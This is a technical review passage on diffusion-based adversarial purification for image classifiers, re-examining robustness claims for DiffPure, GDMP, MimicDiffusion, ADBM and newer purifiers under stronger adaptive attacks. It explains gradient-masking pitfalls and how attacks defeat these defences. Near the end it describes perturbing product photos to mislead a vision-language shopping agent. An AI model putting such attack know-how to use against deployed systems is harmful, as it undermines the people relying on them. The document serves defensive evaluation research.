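Deep-learning software normally discards the record of a calculation after computing a gradient from it. Unless the attacker changes this setting, the software treats g as a constant, and backpropagation can't trace the purified image back to the input. Kassis and colleagues conclude that Song and Lai's attack had no meaningful gradient to follow, which is the simplest kind of gradient masking.

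Their toolkit keeps the record of each guidance gradient, calculates how the input affects the result through every guided step, and sums these contributions. For GDMP, it also adds the gradient that returns through the noising formula.

Kassis and colleagues measured the effect of leaving guidance out of the gradient calculation for one CIFAR-10 image purified with GDMP. At a depth of 36 steps, the error was more than 10,000 times the length of the correct gradient, which they interpret as a sign that the faulty gradient points in a meaningless direction. An error that large means the faulty gradient was about 10,000 times too long, but excess length alone does not weaken a PGD attack. Squared-error guidance shrinks differences between images at every step, so a gradient calculated without this shrinkage will be too long even where its direction is useful.

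The Manhattan distance also makes the attack harder. Its gradient consists of plus and minus ones, which stay the same when the input changes slightly. If the code follows the published formulas exactly, the second derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere, and computing it correctly does not help the attacker. The attacker would have to substitute a smooth function on the backward pass, as in BPDA. The attack by Kassis and colleagues found a useful direction, so the code they tested may be smoother than the formulas.

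The evaluation used 128 purifications both to average the gradient and to judge the result. With WideResNet-28-10, MimicDiffusion's robust accuracy was 2.73% when a single failed purification counted as a failure and 25.78% under a majority vote. With WideResNet-70-16, the figures were 4.30% and 27.73%.

The majority-vote results are more informative, because the lower figures probably include many accidental failures. Even with a majority vote, which strengthens the defence, MimicDiffusion's accuracy fell 67 points from the published 92.67%. DiffPure scored 47.72% with a vote of the same size and the larger classifier, 20 points more than MimicDiffusion. GDMP's five-point lead is small enough to be chance.

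### Lee and Kim's multi-step purifier

Lee and Kim proposed their own purifier in the same paper as their attack. They had found that purifying an image several times in a row raised robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy, and that adding less noise in the early rounds helped. On CIFAR-10, their purifier runs eight rounds: four with 30 steps of noise, two with 50 and two with 125. Each round uses as many denoising steps as noising steps, for a total of 470 denoising steps. The defence combines the classifier's output over ten such runs.

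Lee and Kim used PGD+EOT with surrogate gradients to attack both purifiers in the table below, with 200 steps on CIFAR-10 and 20 on ImageNet. They attacked the adversarially trained classifiers with 20 steps of PGD.

| Dataset | Classifier | Multi-step purifier, robust accuracy (%) | DiffPure, robust accuracy (%) | Best adversarially trained rival, robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10 | 55.82 | 46.84 | 66.01 |
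| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 56.88 | 51.13 | 69.97 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ResNet-50 | 42.15 | 38.71 | 39.11 |

The purifier outperformed DiffPure in all three tests, but it beat adversarial training only on ImageNet, where it led by three points against a short attack. On CIFAR-10, it scored 88.40% under BPDA, 33 points higher than under surrogate gradients.

The surrogate may have made the multi-step purifier look more robust than it is. In Lee and Kim's strongest attack on CIFAR-10, the surrogate replaced the purifier's 470 denoising steps with seven, spread over three rounds. With DiffPure, cutting the surrogate from 20 steps to four raised the score by 16 points. Against the multi-step purifier, however, a surrogate with 20 steps over four rounds gave a score of 56.80%, a slightly weaker attack than with seven steps.

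Checkpointing would allow a full-gradient attack on this purifier, but the attack would be slow. Du and colleagues needed 18 minutes per image for DiffPure's 100 steps. At the same rate, 470 steps would take about 85 minutes per image, or a month for 512 images on one graphics card. Kassis and colleagues did not test the multi-step purifier.

The closest thing to an independent check is a small ImageNet experiment by Räber and colleagues on a version with nine denoising steps. That version averaged 28.1% accuracy under attack, or about 20% when the images it misclassified before the attack are included. This doesn't contradict the published 42.15%, because the experiment allowed perturbations twice as large and used far fewer denoising steps.

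### ADBM

DiffPure uses a diffusion model that has learned to denoise clean images and has never seen an attacked one. ADBM, a purifier from 2024, changes this by training the model further on adversarial perturbations. During training, the noised image at depth t is

x(t) = √α(t)·x + √(1−α(t))·ε + k(t)·δ

k(t) = α(T)·(1−α(t)) / ( √α(t)·(1−α(T)) )

where x is the clean image, δ the perturbation and T the depth at which purification starts. At depth T, k equals √α(T), so the formula gives an ordinary noised copy of the attacked image. At depth 0, k is zero and only the clean image remains. The network learns to predict the noise plus a share of the perturbation, and so to remove both.

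Each training step works as follows:

1. The developer draws a clean image, a noise level and one set of noise.
2. Three steps of PGD find a perturbation within 8/255 that makes the classifier mislabel the network's estimate of the clean image. The noise level and the noise stay fixed, so there is no need to average gradients.
3. The developer adjusts the diffusion network to remove this perturbation along with the noise, and leaves the classifier unchanged.

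This method resembles adversarial training, but it changes the purifier instead of the classifier. It takes about a tenth as many steps as training the original diffusion model. A purifier trained with one classifier also worked about as well with two others, so a new classifier may not require new training.

The developers attacked ADBM and DiffPure with the same full-gradient attack, which ran 200 PGD steps with 20 gradients per step. Both purifiers used WideResNet-70-16, 100 noising steps and five deterministic denoising steps. The ℓ₁ limit restricts the sum of all changes to the image.

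| Perturbation limit | DiffPure, robust accuracy (%) | ADBM, robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 42.2 ± 2.1 | 47.7 ± 2.2 |
| ℓ₁, 12 | 44.3 ± 1.3 | 49.6 ± 2.2 |
| ℓ₂, 1 | 60.8 ± 2.3 | 63.3 ± 1.9 |
| Average | 49.1 ± 1.7 | 53.5 ± 2.1 |

ADBM gained 4.4 points on average and lost 0.6 points of clean accuracy. It also gained under the ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ limits, which its training had not used. Its developers made three choices in generating the training perturbations: they used the classifier, fixed the noise level and fixed the noise. When they left out any one of these, the average fell to about 50%, close to DiffPure's.

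The size of the gain depends on which version of DiffPure is the baseline. DiffPure as published, with 100 random denoising steps, scored 45.83% under the same attack, which is 1.9 points below ADBM and within the variation between runs. The five-step version matched ADBM's robustness when it added more noise, reaching 47.85% at 130 noising steps, but its clean accuracy was 89.84% compared with ADBM's 91.9%. So ADBM's training seems to add about two points of clean accuracy at the same robustness and to make purification much faster than in the published DiffPure. ADBM still scored far below the best adversarially trained classifier in the comparison, which reached 70.72% under the ℓ∞ limit.

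*ADBM* also gives a theoretical guarantee. For purification in a single deterministic step, the expected squared distance between the purified image and the clean one is at most

T·(1−α(T))/α(T)

times the training loss. At 100 steps this factor is about 11. Unlike DiffPure's distance bound, this one could in principle reach zero. In practice the loss can't, because noise destroys information that no network can fully recover. The theorem also assumes that the loss stays equally low on the attacked image, whereas an adaptive attacker looks for perturbations that the trained network handles badly.

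The ADBM paper used a stronger attack than most earlier papers had, so its figure is more credible than the original ones for GDMP and MimicDiffusion. But the same people designed the defence and the attack, and Kassis and colleagues did not test ADBM.

The developers also re-tested Purify++, which adds Langevin steps to the denoising and adjusts the amount of randomness. It scored 43.75% under the ℓ∞ limit, about the same as DiffPure, but averaged 46.35% over the three limits, nearly three points below DiffPure's average.

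### Original and later figures

The figures below are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 unless otherwise noted. Classifiers and attack lengths vary between rows. The last two columns include only tests by people other than the purifier's developers.

| Purifier | Original attack | Original robust accuracy (%) | Later attack | Later robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDMP | Blind attack on the classifier | 90.06 | BPDA (Lee and Kim) | 75.59 |
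| GDMP | Blind attack on the classifier | 90.06 | PGD+EOT, surrogate gradients (Lee and Kim) | 24.06 |
| GDMP | Blind attack on the classifier | 90.06 | Full gradients, one purification (Kassis and colleagues) | 19.53 |
| GDMP | Blind attack on the classifier | 90.06 | Full gradients, any of ten fails (Kassis and colleagues) | 7.03 |
| MimicDiffusion | AutoAttack without guidance gradients | 92.67 | Full gradients, majority of 128 fails (Kassis and colleagues) | 25.78 |
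| MimicDiffusion | AutoAttack without guidance gradients | 92.67 | Full gradients, any of 128 fails (Kassis and colleagues) | 2.73 |
| Multi-step purifier | PGD+EOT, surrogate gradients | 55.82 | No independent test found | – |
| Multi-step purifier, ImageNet at 4/255 | PGD+EOT, surrogate gradients | 42.15 | No independent test of the full purifier found | – |
| ADBM | PGD+EOT, full gradients | 47.7 | No independent test found | – |

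## Which of DiffPure's claims survived

Nie and colleagues reported that DiffPure outperforms adversarial training, resists types of attack it was not designed for, makes robust classifiers more robust, and works with existing classifiers while keeping clean accuracy high. Later tests found that adversarial training outperforms DiffPure and that purification weakens robust classifiers. DiffPure still resists some unseen types of attack better than adversarial training does, and it requires no change to the classifier.

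### Comparison with adversarial training

Stronger attacks lowered DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 20 points but hardly changed the figures for adversarially trained classifiers, for which AutoAttack was already a good test. Lee and Kim ran both PGD and AutoAttack on each defence. By the lower of the two results, the best adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 scored 63.38% and DiffPure 46.84%. DiffPure therefore trailed by more than 16 points, after leading by five in the original comparison.

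The same reversal occurs on other datasets. The table lists the best adversarially trained classifier in each test. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

| Dataset and limit | Classifier | DiffPure, robust accuracy (%) | Best adversarially trained rival (%) | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10 | 46.84 | 63.38 | Lee and Kim |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 44.53 | 70.90 | Chen and colleagues |
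| SVHN, 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10 | 34.30 | 60.90 | Lee and Kim |
| SVHN, 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10 | 39.7 | 64.00 | *ADBM* |
| ImageNet-100, 4/255 | ResNet-50 | 22.2 | 50.3 | *ADBM* |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ResNet-50 | 38.71 | 39.11 | Lee and Kim |

The classifier that scored 70.90% was trained partly on images generated by a diffusion model, about 50 million of them according to *ADBM*. On CIFAR-10, diffusion models have so far helped more by supplying training images than by purifying test images.

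Only the last row is close, and it comes from an attack with just 20 PGD steps. DiffPure falls behind under stronger attacks on the full ImageNet dataset. With ResNet-50, Kang and colleagues measured its robust accuracy at 28.13% and Du and colleagues at 24.00%, both at least nine points below the best adversarially trained ResNet-50. With WideResNet-50-2, DiffPure scored 31.25% under DiffAttack, compared with 39.25% for the adversarially trained model. Each of these tests has weaknesses, including small samples and doubts about DiffAttack's gradients, but DiffPure trails in all of them.

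The result is less clear for the vision transformer DeiT-S. DiffPure scored 32.81% with it and the best adversarially trained version scored 35.50%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On ImageNet-100 the gap is 28 points, although *ADBM* tested DiffPure there with only five deterministic denoising steps. The same change lowered the score by less than four points on CIFAR-10, so it probably doesn't explain much of the gap.

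### Comparison with earlier purifiers

DiffPure's lead over earlier purifiers held up better. Nie and colleagues had measured an 11-point lead over the purifier by Yoon and colleagues under BPDA, an attack that works badly on both. With better gradients, Lee and Kim found a lead of 13 points with the smaller classifier and 14 with the larger one. *ADBM* reports a smaller lead, with 42.2% for its five-step version of DiffPure and 37.65% for the purifier by Yoon and colleagues. The purifier by Shi and colleagues, also from 2021, scored only 4.56% in that test.

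### Unseen types of attack

An adversarially trained classifier is most robust to the kind of perturbation used in its training. A purifier isn't trained on adversarial perturbations, so Nie and colleagues expected it to handle different kinds equally well. They tested DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-50 classifier. It scored 70.0% against ℓ∞ perturbations, 70.9% against ℓ₂ perturbations and 55.0% against a spatial attack that slightly warps the image. The best scores from rivals designed for unseen attacks were 40.0%, 34.9% and 49.6%, respectively.

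Two later papers re-evaluated DiffPure with full gradients, using WideResNet-70-16. Chen and colleagues kept the noising depth of 0.125, while *ADBM* used a depth of 0.1 and five deterministic denoising steps. A dash means the paper did not test that limit.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Nie and colleagues (%) | Chen and colleagues (%) | *ADBM* (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 70.0 | 40.62 | 42.2 |
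| ℓ₂, 0.5 | – | 75.59 | – |
| ℓ₂, 1 | 70.9 | – | 60.8 |
| ℓ₁, 12 | – | – | 44.3 |
| Spatial, 0.05 | 55.0 | 12.89 | – |

The ℓ₂ result fell by about ten points, the ℓ∞ result by nearly 30 and the spatial result by more than 40. But the claim was about DiffPure's advantage over adversarial training, so it also depends on how adversarially trained classifiers perform under the same attacks. The next table compares DiffPure with the best classifier trained only on ℓ∞ perturbations, for which all of these attacks are unseen. The ℓ₂ result at 0.5 and the spatial result come from Chen and colleagues, and the rest from *ADBM*.

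| Dataset and attack | DiffPure (%) | Best ℓ∞-trained classifier (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ₂, 0.5 | 75.59 | 69.73 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ₂, 1 | 60.8 | 32.29 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ₁, 12 | 44.3 | 12.06 |
| CIFAR-10, spatial, 0.05 | 12.89 | 4.88 |
| SVHN, ℓ₂, 1 | 63.3 | 6.76 |
| SVHN, ℓ₁, 12 | 46.1 | 0.16 |
| ImageNet-100, ℓ₂, 2 | 58.4 | 25.0 |
| ImageNet-100, ℓ₁, 75 | 55.5 | 3.9 |

DiffPure leads in every row, often by a wide margin. Its largest lead is 57 points, under the ℓ₂ limit on SVHN, but on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100 it leads most under the ℓ₁ limit, which restricts the sum of all changes. An ℓ₁ limit of 12 lets an attacker change a dozen colour values in a CIFAR-10 image from one extreme to the other if nothing else changes. A classifier trained on changes of at most 8/255 has had no training on changes this large. Denoising networks are good at removing isolated specks, which may explain DiffPure's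 larger lead under this limit.

These ℓ₁ results come from a single research group. Its PGD attack on DiffPure was also less standardised than the AutoAttack it used on the adversarially trained classifiers. A better ℓ₁ attack could narrow the gap, but closing it would require breaking a further 32% of the CIFAR-10 images.

Whether DiffPure beats adversarial training on average depends on which attacks are averaged. *ADBM* averages ℓ∞, ℓ₁ and the larger ℓ₂ limit, which gives 49.1% for DiffPure and at most 36.20% for adversarial training. Chen and colleagues average ℓ∞, the smaller ℓ₂ limit and the spatial attack. On that average, DiffPure scores 43.03%, or 43.35% at a depth of 0.1, while the best ℓ∞-trained classifier scores 47.85%. Both averages are valid, but an attacker who can choose the type of perturbation will use whichever works best, and DiffPure's worst result against the three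 attacks in the second average is 12.89%.

Adversarial training can also carry over to other types of perturbation. In tests by Chen and colleagues, a classifier trained only on ℓ₂ perturbations scored 53.32% against ℓ∞ perturbations, about nine points more than DiffPure at its better depth. Neither defence had been trained on ℓ∞ attacks.

The claim about spatial attacks did not survive. DiffPure's 12.89% is higher than the results for ordinary adversarial training, but perceptual adversarial training scored 39.65%. This method trains on perturbations limited by a measure of visual similarity instead of the size of the change to each pixel. Its clean accuracy was only 75.59%, however, and it used an older and smaller classifier. Kassis and colleagues later used a spatial attack to break every purifier they tested, even under majority vote.

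Chen and colleagues also object that DiffPure needs a different noising depth for each type of attack, because the defender may not know the type in advance. Their results suggest this is a minor problem. Raising the depth from 0.1 to 0.125 lowered robust accuracy by four points under the ℓ∞ limit, raised it by three under the ℓ₂ limit and made no difference to the spatial attack. Clean accuracy fell by 3.5 points.

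### Attackers without access to the model

DiffPure does much better against attackers who can't compute gradients through it. *ADBM* tested it on CIFAR-10 with three attacks that only send images to the defended classifier and observe its output. Two were random or directional searches with 5,000 steps, and the third estimated the gradient from small random changes to the image. DiffPure's accuracy was between 90.33% and 90.92%, about two points below its clean accuracy of 92.51%. The strongest adversarially trained classifier scored between 76.30% and 82.13%.

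Part of this lead probably comes from the randomness in DiffPure's output, which interferes with attacks that compare the result of one query with the next. An attacker could reduce this noise by averaging many outputs per image, but would need many more queries.

A fourth attack built perturbations on the undefended classifier and transferred them to the defended one. DiffPure scored 90.16% and the best adversarially trained classifier 90.34%. This attack did not account for purification, although anyone can download a diffusion model and build a similar purifier to practise on. Practising on the three-step purifier in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* was enough to defeat DiffPure on most images. DiffPure's advantage therefore holds mainly against attackers who don't know about the purifier or don't consider it.

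The same pattern appears with less common kinds of perturbation. On ImageNet-100, *ADBM* tested four attacks that had no access to the purifier, including one that adds patch-like noise and two that use diffusion models to create adversarial images. Against these three, DiffPure scored 38.4%, 39.8% and 71.9%, while the better of two adversarially trained classifiers scored 29.4%, 28.5% and 49.8%. DiffPure's lowest score was 30.1%, against the fourth attack, which recolours the image. Nie and colleagues had already listed sensitivity to colour as a limitation of DiffPure.

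### Purification in front of a robust classifier

In the original evaluation, Nie and colleagues placed DiffPure in front of an adversarially trained classifier and found the combination more robust than either defence alone. They recommended adding purification to existing robust classifiers. However, their test relied on the adjoint gradient, which made attacks on any system containing DiffPure weaker than attacks on the classifier alone.

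Lee and Kim repeated the experiment with PGD+EOT on two adversarially trained classifiers. They shortened the denoising to five steps in both the attack and the defence, so the attacker did not need a surrogate.

| Classifier | No purification (%) | 100 noising steps (%) | 200 noising steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues (2021) | 69.03 | 58.24 | 52.97 |
| TRADES | 55.32 | 54.02 | 51.52 |

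Purification lowered robust accuracy in every case, and more noise lowered it further. The drop for TRADES at 100 steps is small enough to be chance, but the 11-point drop for the stronger classifier is not. Using only five denoising steps may have damaged the images and made the drops larger.

The tests in *DiffHammer* support the finding. With 20 denoising steps instead of five, purification still lowered the AWP classifier's score by about eight points, and Wang and colleagues warn that common purifiers "may degrade the performance of robust models".

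The size of the changes that purification makes may be the reason. Liu and Wei measured that purification moves a CIFAR-10 image, on average, more than twice as far from the original as any perturbation within 8/255 can. A robust classifier has learned to tolerate the smaller change, but after purification it has to handle the larger one plus whatever remains of the attack. Most of the larger change affects details that matter little to an ordinary classifier, but nobody seems to have checked whether the same is true of a robust one. Training the classifier on purified images might reduce the loss.

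In Lee and Kim's tests, DiffPure scored 51.13% with an ordinary WideResNet-70-16, while a similar purifier scored 58.24% with a robust classifier. Switching DiffPure to a robust classifier therefore seems to help, but using the robust classifier alone would help more, at least against ℓ∞ perturbations. Lee and Kim did not test a purifier with a robust classifier against other types of perturbation, where purification is more useful.

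### Clean accuracy and existing classifiers

Other groups have confirmed DiffPure's clean accuracy. Later tests of the published procedure on CIFAR-10 gave between 88.8% and 91%, close to the original figures. WideResNet-70-16 alone labels 97.02% of images correctly, so purification lowers its accuracy by six or seven points.

Whether this is better than adversarial training depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-10 it no longer is, because the classifier with 70.90% robust accuracy has a clean accuracy of 93.36%, compared with 90.97% for DiffPure in the same test. DiffPure is still ahead on ImageNet, where Lee and Kim measured a clean accuracy of 71.48% for DiffPure and 63.86% for the most robust adversarially trained ResNet-50. On ImageNet-100, however, two newer adversarially trained classifiers were slightly ahead of it.

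DiffPure also works without retraining the classifier, as originally claimed. Researchers have attached it to several kinds of unmodified convolutional network and vision transformer. But it needs a diffusion model suited to the images. Lee and Kim had to train one for SVHN, and *ADBM* trained new ones for three datasets.

But DiffPure protects some classifiers better than others. *ADBM* reports that the five-step version of DiffPure gave 42.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-28-10, but only 25.0% with a vision transformer. Nie and colleagues had found that DiffPure's advantage was greatest with a vision transformer, but their result was on ImageNet. Developers can't assume that robustness measured with one classifier will carry over to another.

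The original paper also named slow purification as a major limitation, which has since become less serious. On an NVIDIA 3090 graphics card, *ADBM* needed 4.42 seconds to purify and classify a CIFAR-10 image with the original 100 denoising steps, 0.25 seconds with five deterministic steps and 0.06 seconds with one. The shorter versions lost only about four points of robust accuracy.

### Certified robustness by denoising

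The results above all come from attacks, so a better attack could lower them. A certified defence comes with a proof that no perturbation below a given size can change its answer. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built one from a diffusion model in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*. Their defence adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the image, denoises each copy in a single step, classifies the results and returns the most common label. It uses an existing diffusion model and classifier without retraining either.

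The proof compares the noise around two images. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ and the right label wins a share p of the votes on the clean image. A perturbation δ moves the centre of the noise, but if δ is small compared with σ, the noisy copies of the clean and attacked images come from almost the same distribution. No denoiser or classifier can then tell them apart well enough to change the vote very much. On the attacked image, the right label must still win at least

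Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ )

of the votes, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below z. The right label therefore keeps its majority whenever

‖δ‖ < σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

The proof covers every perturbation of that length, including any that an attacker might find with perfect gradients and unlimited time. Because it gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, rather than the upper bound an attack gives, gradient masking cannot inflate the result.

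The guarantee requires many samples, because p has to be estimated from actual votes. With σ = 0.25, certifying a perturbation of length 0.5 requires the right label to win at least 97.7% of the votes. Even if every vote agrees, a tester needs about 300 votes to be 99.9% sure that the true share is that high, and more if any disagree. *ADBM* describes this sampling as a major obstacle to practical use.

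Carlini and colleagues certified 71% accuracy on ImageNet for perturbations of ℓ₂ length up to 0.5. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel image, a perturbation of that length changes each colour value by only about a third of one step on the 0 to 255 scale. The usual ℓ∞ limit for ImageNet, 4/255, allows an ℓ₂ length of about 6, twelve times as much. The 71% therefore doesn't conflict with the much lower figures for DiffPure under ℓ∞ attacks.

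DiffPure also starts by adding Gaussian noise, so a large enough vote over its purifications would give the same kind of guarantee. But at the diffusion depth it uses for CIFAR-10, the largest perturbation within 8/255 shifts the noised image by about ten standard deviations of the noise. Certifying an image against that perturbation would require the wrong labels to receive fewer than one vote in 10²³. As published, DiffPure purifies each image once and has no certificate.

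## How papers on new purifiers report robustness

Without a certificate, a purifier's robust accuracy is only as reliable as the attack used to measure it. Four papers from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the re-evaluations of DiffPure have changed how some researchers attack purifiers. Two adopted Lee and Kim's attack settings, one computed exact gradients by checkpointing, and one went back to BPDA. None used DiffPure's original robust accuracy of 70.64% as a baseline.

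### Four recent evaluations

*Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (Pei, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduced FreqPure. At every denoising step, FreqPure copies the strength of the input's low frequencies (its broad, gradual patterns) into the purified image. It also keeps the phase of these frequencies, which records where shapes lie, close to the input's.

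In *NADD*, Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) add far more noise than DiffPure does. To keep the object recognisable, their purifier pulls the image towards a random point at a set distance from the input. It needs fewer than 40 denoising steps, which they say makes it practical to compute full gradients.

The other two papers apply purification to new tasks. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (Kayhan and Yan, 2026) protects detectors that tell genuine speech from synthetic speech. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests purifiers for AI agents that read web pages as images.

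| Paper | Gradient | Attack and steps | Random runs per step | Test sample | How the final result counts | DiffPure baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pei and colleagues | Surrogate | PGD, 200 (20 on ImageNet) | 20 | 512 images | Apparently one purification, averaged over three runs | Lee and Kim's figure, misprinted for one classifier |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Full | PGD, 200 (20 on ImageNet) | 20 | 512 images | Apparently one purification | Lee and Kim's figure |
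| Kayhan and Yan | BPDA | PGD, 20 | 8 | 120 fake and 120 genuine recordings | Apparently one pass through the defence | Their own audio version |
| Lin and colleagues | Full | PGD, 60 | 2 | 60 pages (20 for two defences) | Worst of three perturbations per page, scored on fresh noise | Their own fixed-noise purifier |

None of the four reports a worst-of-N result, so their figures don't measure the risk from an attacker who resubmits the same input.

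### Baselines copied from other papers

Pei and colleagues list DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-28-10 as 56.84%, ten points above the 46.84% that Lee and Kim measured. This looks like a copying error, because the standard deviation beside it, 0.59, is the same as in the next row. Pei and colleagues treat 56.84% as the second-best result and claim a lead of 2.55 points for FreqPure. With the right figure, Lee and Kim's multi-step purifier would be second at 55.82%, and FreqPure's lead would grow to 3.57 points. A reader who took the DiffPure baseline from this table would overstate its robustness by ten points.

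Nguyen and colleagues print the correct 46.84%, but their ImageNet comparison may mix results from different attacks. They claim a record 44.23% under AutoAttack, two points above the multi-step purifier's 42.15%. Lee and Kim obtained that 42.15%, and the 38.71% for DiffPure in the same table, with PGD+EOT. Three of the figures for adversarially trained classifiers also match figures that Pei and colleagues label as PGD results. If the 44.23% comes from AutoAttack, the lead may reflect a weaker attack. If it comes from PGD and is mislabeled, the lead is still too small to distinguish from sampling error.

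Both papers also kept Lee and Kim's short ImageNet attack of 20 steps. FreqPure scored 59.77% under this attack, using a surrogate gradient. Longer attacks with full gradients had lowered DiffPure's ImageNet score to at least ten points below Lee and Kim's result, so FreqPure's score could also fall considerably under such attacks.

### Two meanings of AutoAttack

Both papers report results under PGD and AutoAttack, as Lee and Kim did. These are the CIFAR-10 figures for WideResNet-28-10 at 8/255, with DiffPure's PGD figure corrected.

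| Defence | PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best adversarially trained classifier | 66.01 | 63.38 |
| DiffPure | 46.84 | 63.60 |
| Multi-step purifier | 55.82 | 70.47 |
| FreqPure | 59.39 | 77.35 |
| NADD | 59.52 | 71.09 |

Every purifier does better than adversarial training under AutoAttack and worse under PGD. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that NADD trails under PGD but say that it "outperforms in AutoAttack benchmarks". The lower of a purifier's two figures is the better estimate of its robustness. By that measure, NADD and FreqPure are about four points behind the best adversarially trained classifier.

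The AutoAttack column also combines results from two different tests. Pei and colleagues state that they used the version for randomised defences on the purifiers and the standard version on everything else. AutoAttack's documentation recommends this, and its software warns the user if the standard version is run on a model whose output changes from run to run. But the version for randomised defences contains fewer attacks, and it still selects an image based on a single random result.

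Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues introduced a public ranking of robust classifiers, based on AutoAttack, in *RobustBench* (2021). They restricted it to models whose predictions are deterministic, which rules out DiffPure and most other diffusion purifiers. They also excluded models that run an optimisation for each input. A purifier's AutoAttack score is therefore not equivalent to a score in that ranking, even if a paper lists both in one column.

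Testing with a weak attack can also mislead developers about which parts of a purifier work. Pei and colleagues used AutoAttack to test FreqPure's two components. Robust accuracy was 71.68% without either component, 77.35% with the amplitude step alone and 77.35% with both. These differences are small compared with AutoAttack's 18-point overstatement of FreqPure's robustness relative to PGD. A weak attack had also hidden a 32-point loss in robustness caused by guidance in GDMP.

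FreqPure keeps the input's low frequencies because attacks on ordinary classifiers changed them least. An attacker who knows about the purifier can concentrate the perturbation in those frequencies, as Kassis and colleagues did with their low-frequency attack on other purifiers. PGD might find such perturbations within 8/255, but only if its gradient includes the step that copies low frequencies from the input. Pei and colleagues say that defences like theirs are hard to evaluate because gradients are difficult to compute accurately and quickly.

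### BPDA on audio

The purifier by Kayhan and Yan first adds a little noise to a recording, removes it, and measures how far the detector's score has shifted. If the shift is large, it purifies the recording more strongly. Otherwise it passes the original to the detector. They report the equal error rate (lower is better), which is the error rate at the threshold where the detector misses fakes and rejects genuine speech equally often.

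The equal error rate on the AASIST detector was 4.25% against attackers who didn't know about the purifier, but rose to 25.00% under an adaptive attack. The adaptive attacker had learned to keep the score shift just below the threshold, so the purifier flagged only a third of the attacked recordings, down from more than 90%. Simply rounding the audio signal gave a lower error rate, 16.67%.

The true error rate under attack could be much higher than 25%. Kayhan and Yan used BPDA because backpropagating through the denoising takes so much computation, but BPDA had overstated DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 35 points. Their attack was also short. On a second detector, RawGAT-ST, the adaptive attack ran for only 20 steps, compared with 100 for their attack on the undefended detector. The new purifier's equal error rate on RawGAT-ST was 13.33%, against 14.17% for their version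 of DiffPure, a difference equivalent to one recording in 120.

They acknowledge that more steps or more random runs could weaken their result. But they cite the DiffPure paper as a precedent for using BPDA and do not cite any of the re-evaluations that found BPDA unreliable.

### Exact gradients and a convergence check

Lin and colleagues had a vision-language model choose one of five products on a web page. The attacker altered the photo of a wrong product by up to 64/255, a visible change. One defence was a plain purifier with a fixed noise level and two denoising steps, similar to a very short DiffPure. With this purifier, the model's accuracy was 85.0% when the attacker didn't know about the defence and 50.8% under an adaptive attack with exact gradients.

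The researchers report a 95% interval of 38.3% to 63.3% around the 50.8% figure. The interval is wide because the test used only 60 pages. They also scored each attacked page on noise that the attack had not used. Repeating the scoring with 32 new draws changed their main results by at most 2.6 points, so chance in the noise draws explains little of the drop.

They then continued the attack on 20 pages from 60 steps to 180 and restarted it once with another version of PGD. The fixed-noise purifier's accuracy fell from 95% to 80%, so the shorter attack had not converged and needed more steps or a restart. The check started from a much higher accuracy than the main test's 50.8%, perhaps because it followed fewer perturbations per page, so it doesn't show how far that figure would fall. Averaging over eight noise draws per step instead of two made no difference for this purifier.

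The same study shows why researchers need to report how they combine several purifications. On questions about text in photographs, one purifier lowered clean accuracy by 10.8 points when the researchers averaged the scores of four purifications, but by only 4.0 points when they took a vote over 20.

It also compares purifiers at equal clean accuracy. SSNI, which estimates a suitable noise level for each image, scored 56.7% against attackers unaware of the defence, while a fixed noise level with the same clean accuracy scored 75.0%. Without that comparison, a developer could have credited SSNI's robustness to its estimates, even though adding more noise to every image worked better.

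### Why the black-box check missed DiffPure's weakness

DiffPure passed the standard check that black-box attacks, which only observe a model's output, should not beat attacks that use its gradients. In black-box tests beyond the Square Attack result in the original paper, DiffPure had a robust accuracy of 82.81% under Square Attack and 83.37% under SPSA, which estimates gradients from small random changes to the input. Its robust accuracy under the gradient-based adjoint attack was lower, at 70.64%.

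The comparison is useful only if the black-box attack is reasonably strong, and DiffPure's noise weakened both kinds of attack. SPSA estimates the gradient as

g ≈ v·[ L(x + c·v) − L(x − c·v) ] / (2c)

where L is the classifier's error, v is a random pattern of plus and minus ones, and c is a small number. Each of the two errors comes from a separate purification with its own noise. If that noise makes L vary with a standard deviation of s, the difference between them has a random error of about 1.4·s, however small c is. The part that carries information about the gradient shrinks with c. Square Attack has the same difficulty.

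Averaging removes this noise slowly. To measure a true difference of d with a standard error of d/2, the attacker has to purify each of the two images about

8s²/d²

times. If the noise is ten times as large as the difference, that makes 800 purifications per image. A search that tries 5,000 changes would then need about four million purifications to attack a single picture.

An attacker with gradients also has to average over the noise, but each backward pass gives the derivatives for all 3,072 colour values at once, so 10 or 20 runs can give a useful direction. DiffPure's adjoint gradient also seems to have worked poorly with random denoising, but it still carried enough information to beat the black-box attacks, which was all the check required.

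AutoAttack's software includes a version of the same check, which warns the user if Square Attack breaks images that the gradient-based attacks did not. The AutoAttack variant for randomised defences omits Square Attack, so this warning can never appear for a purifier.

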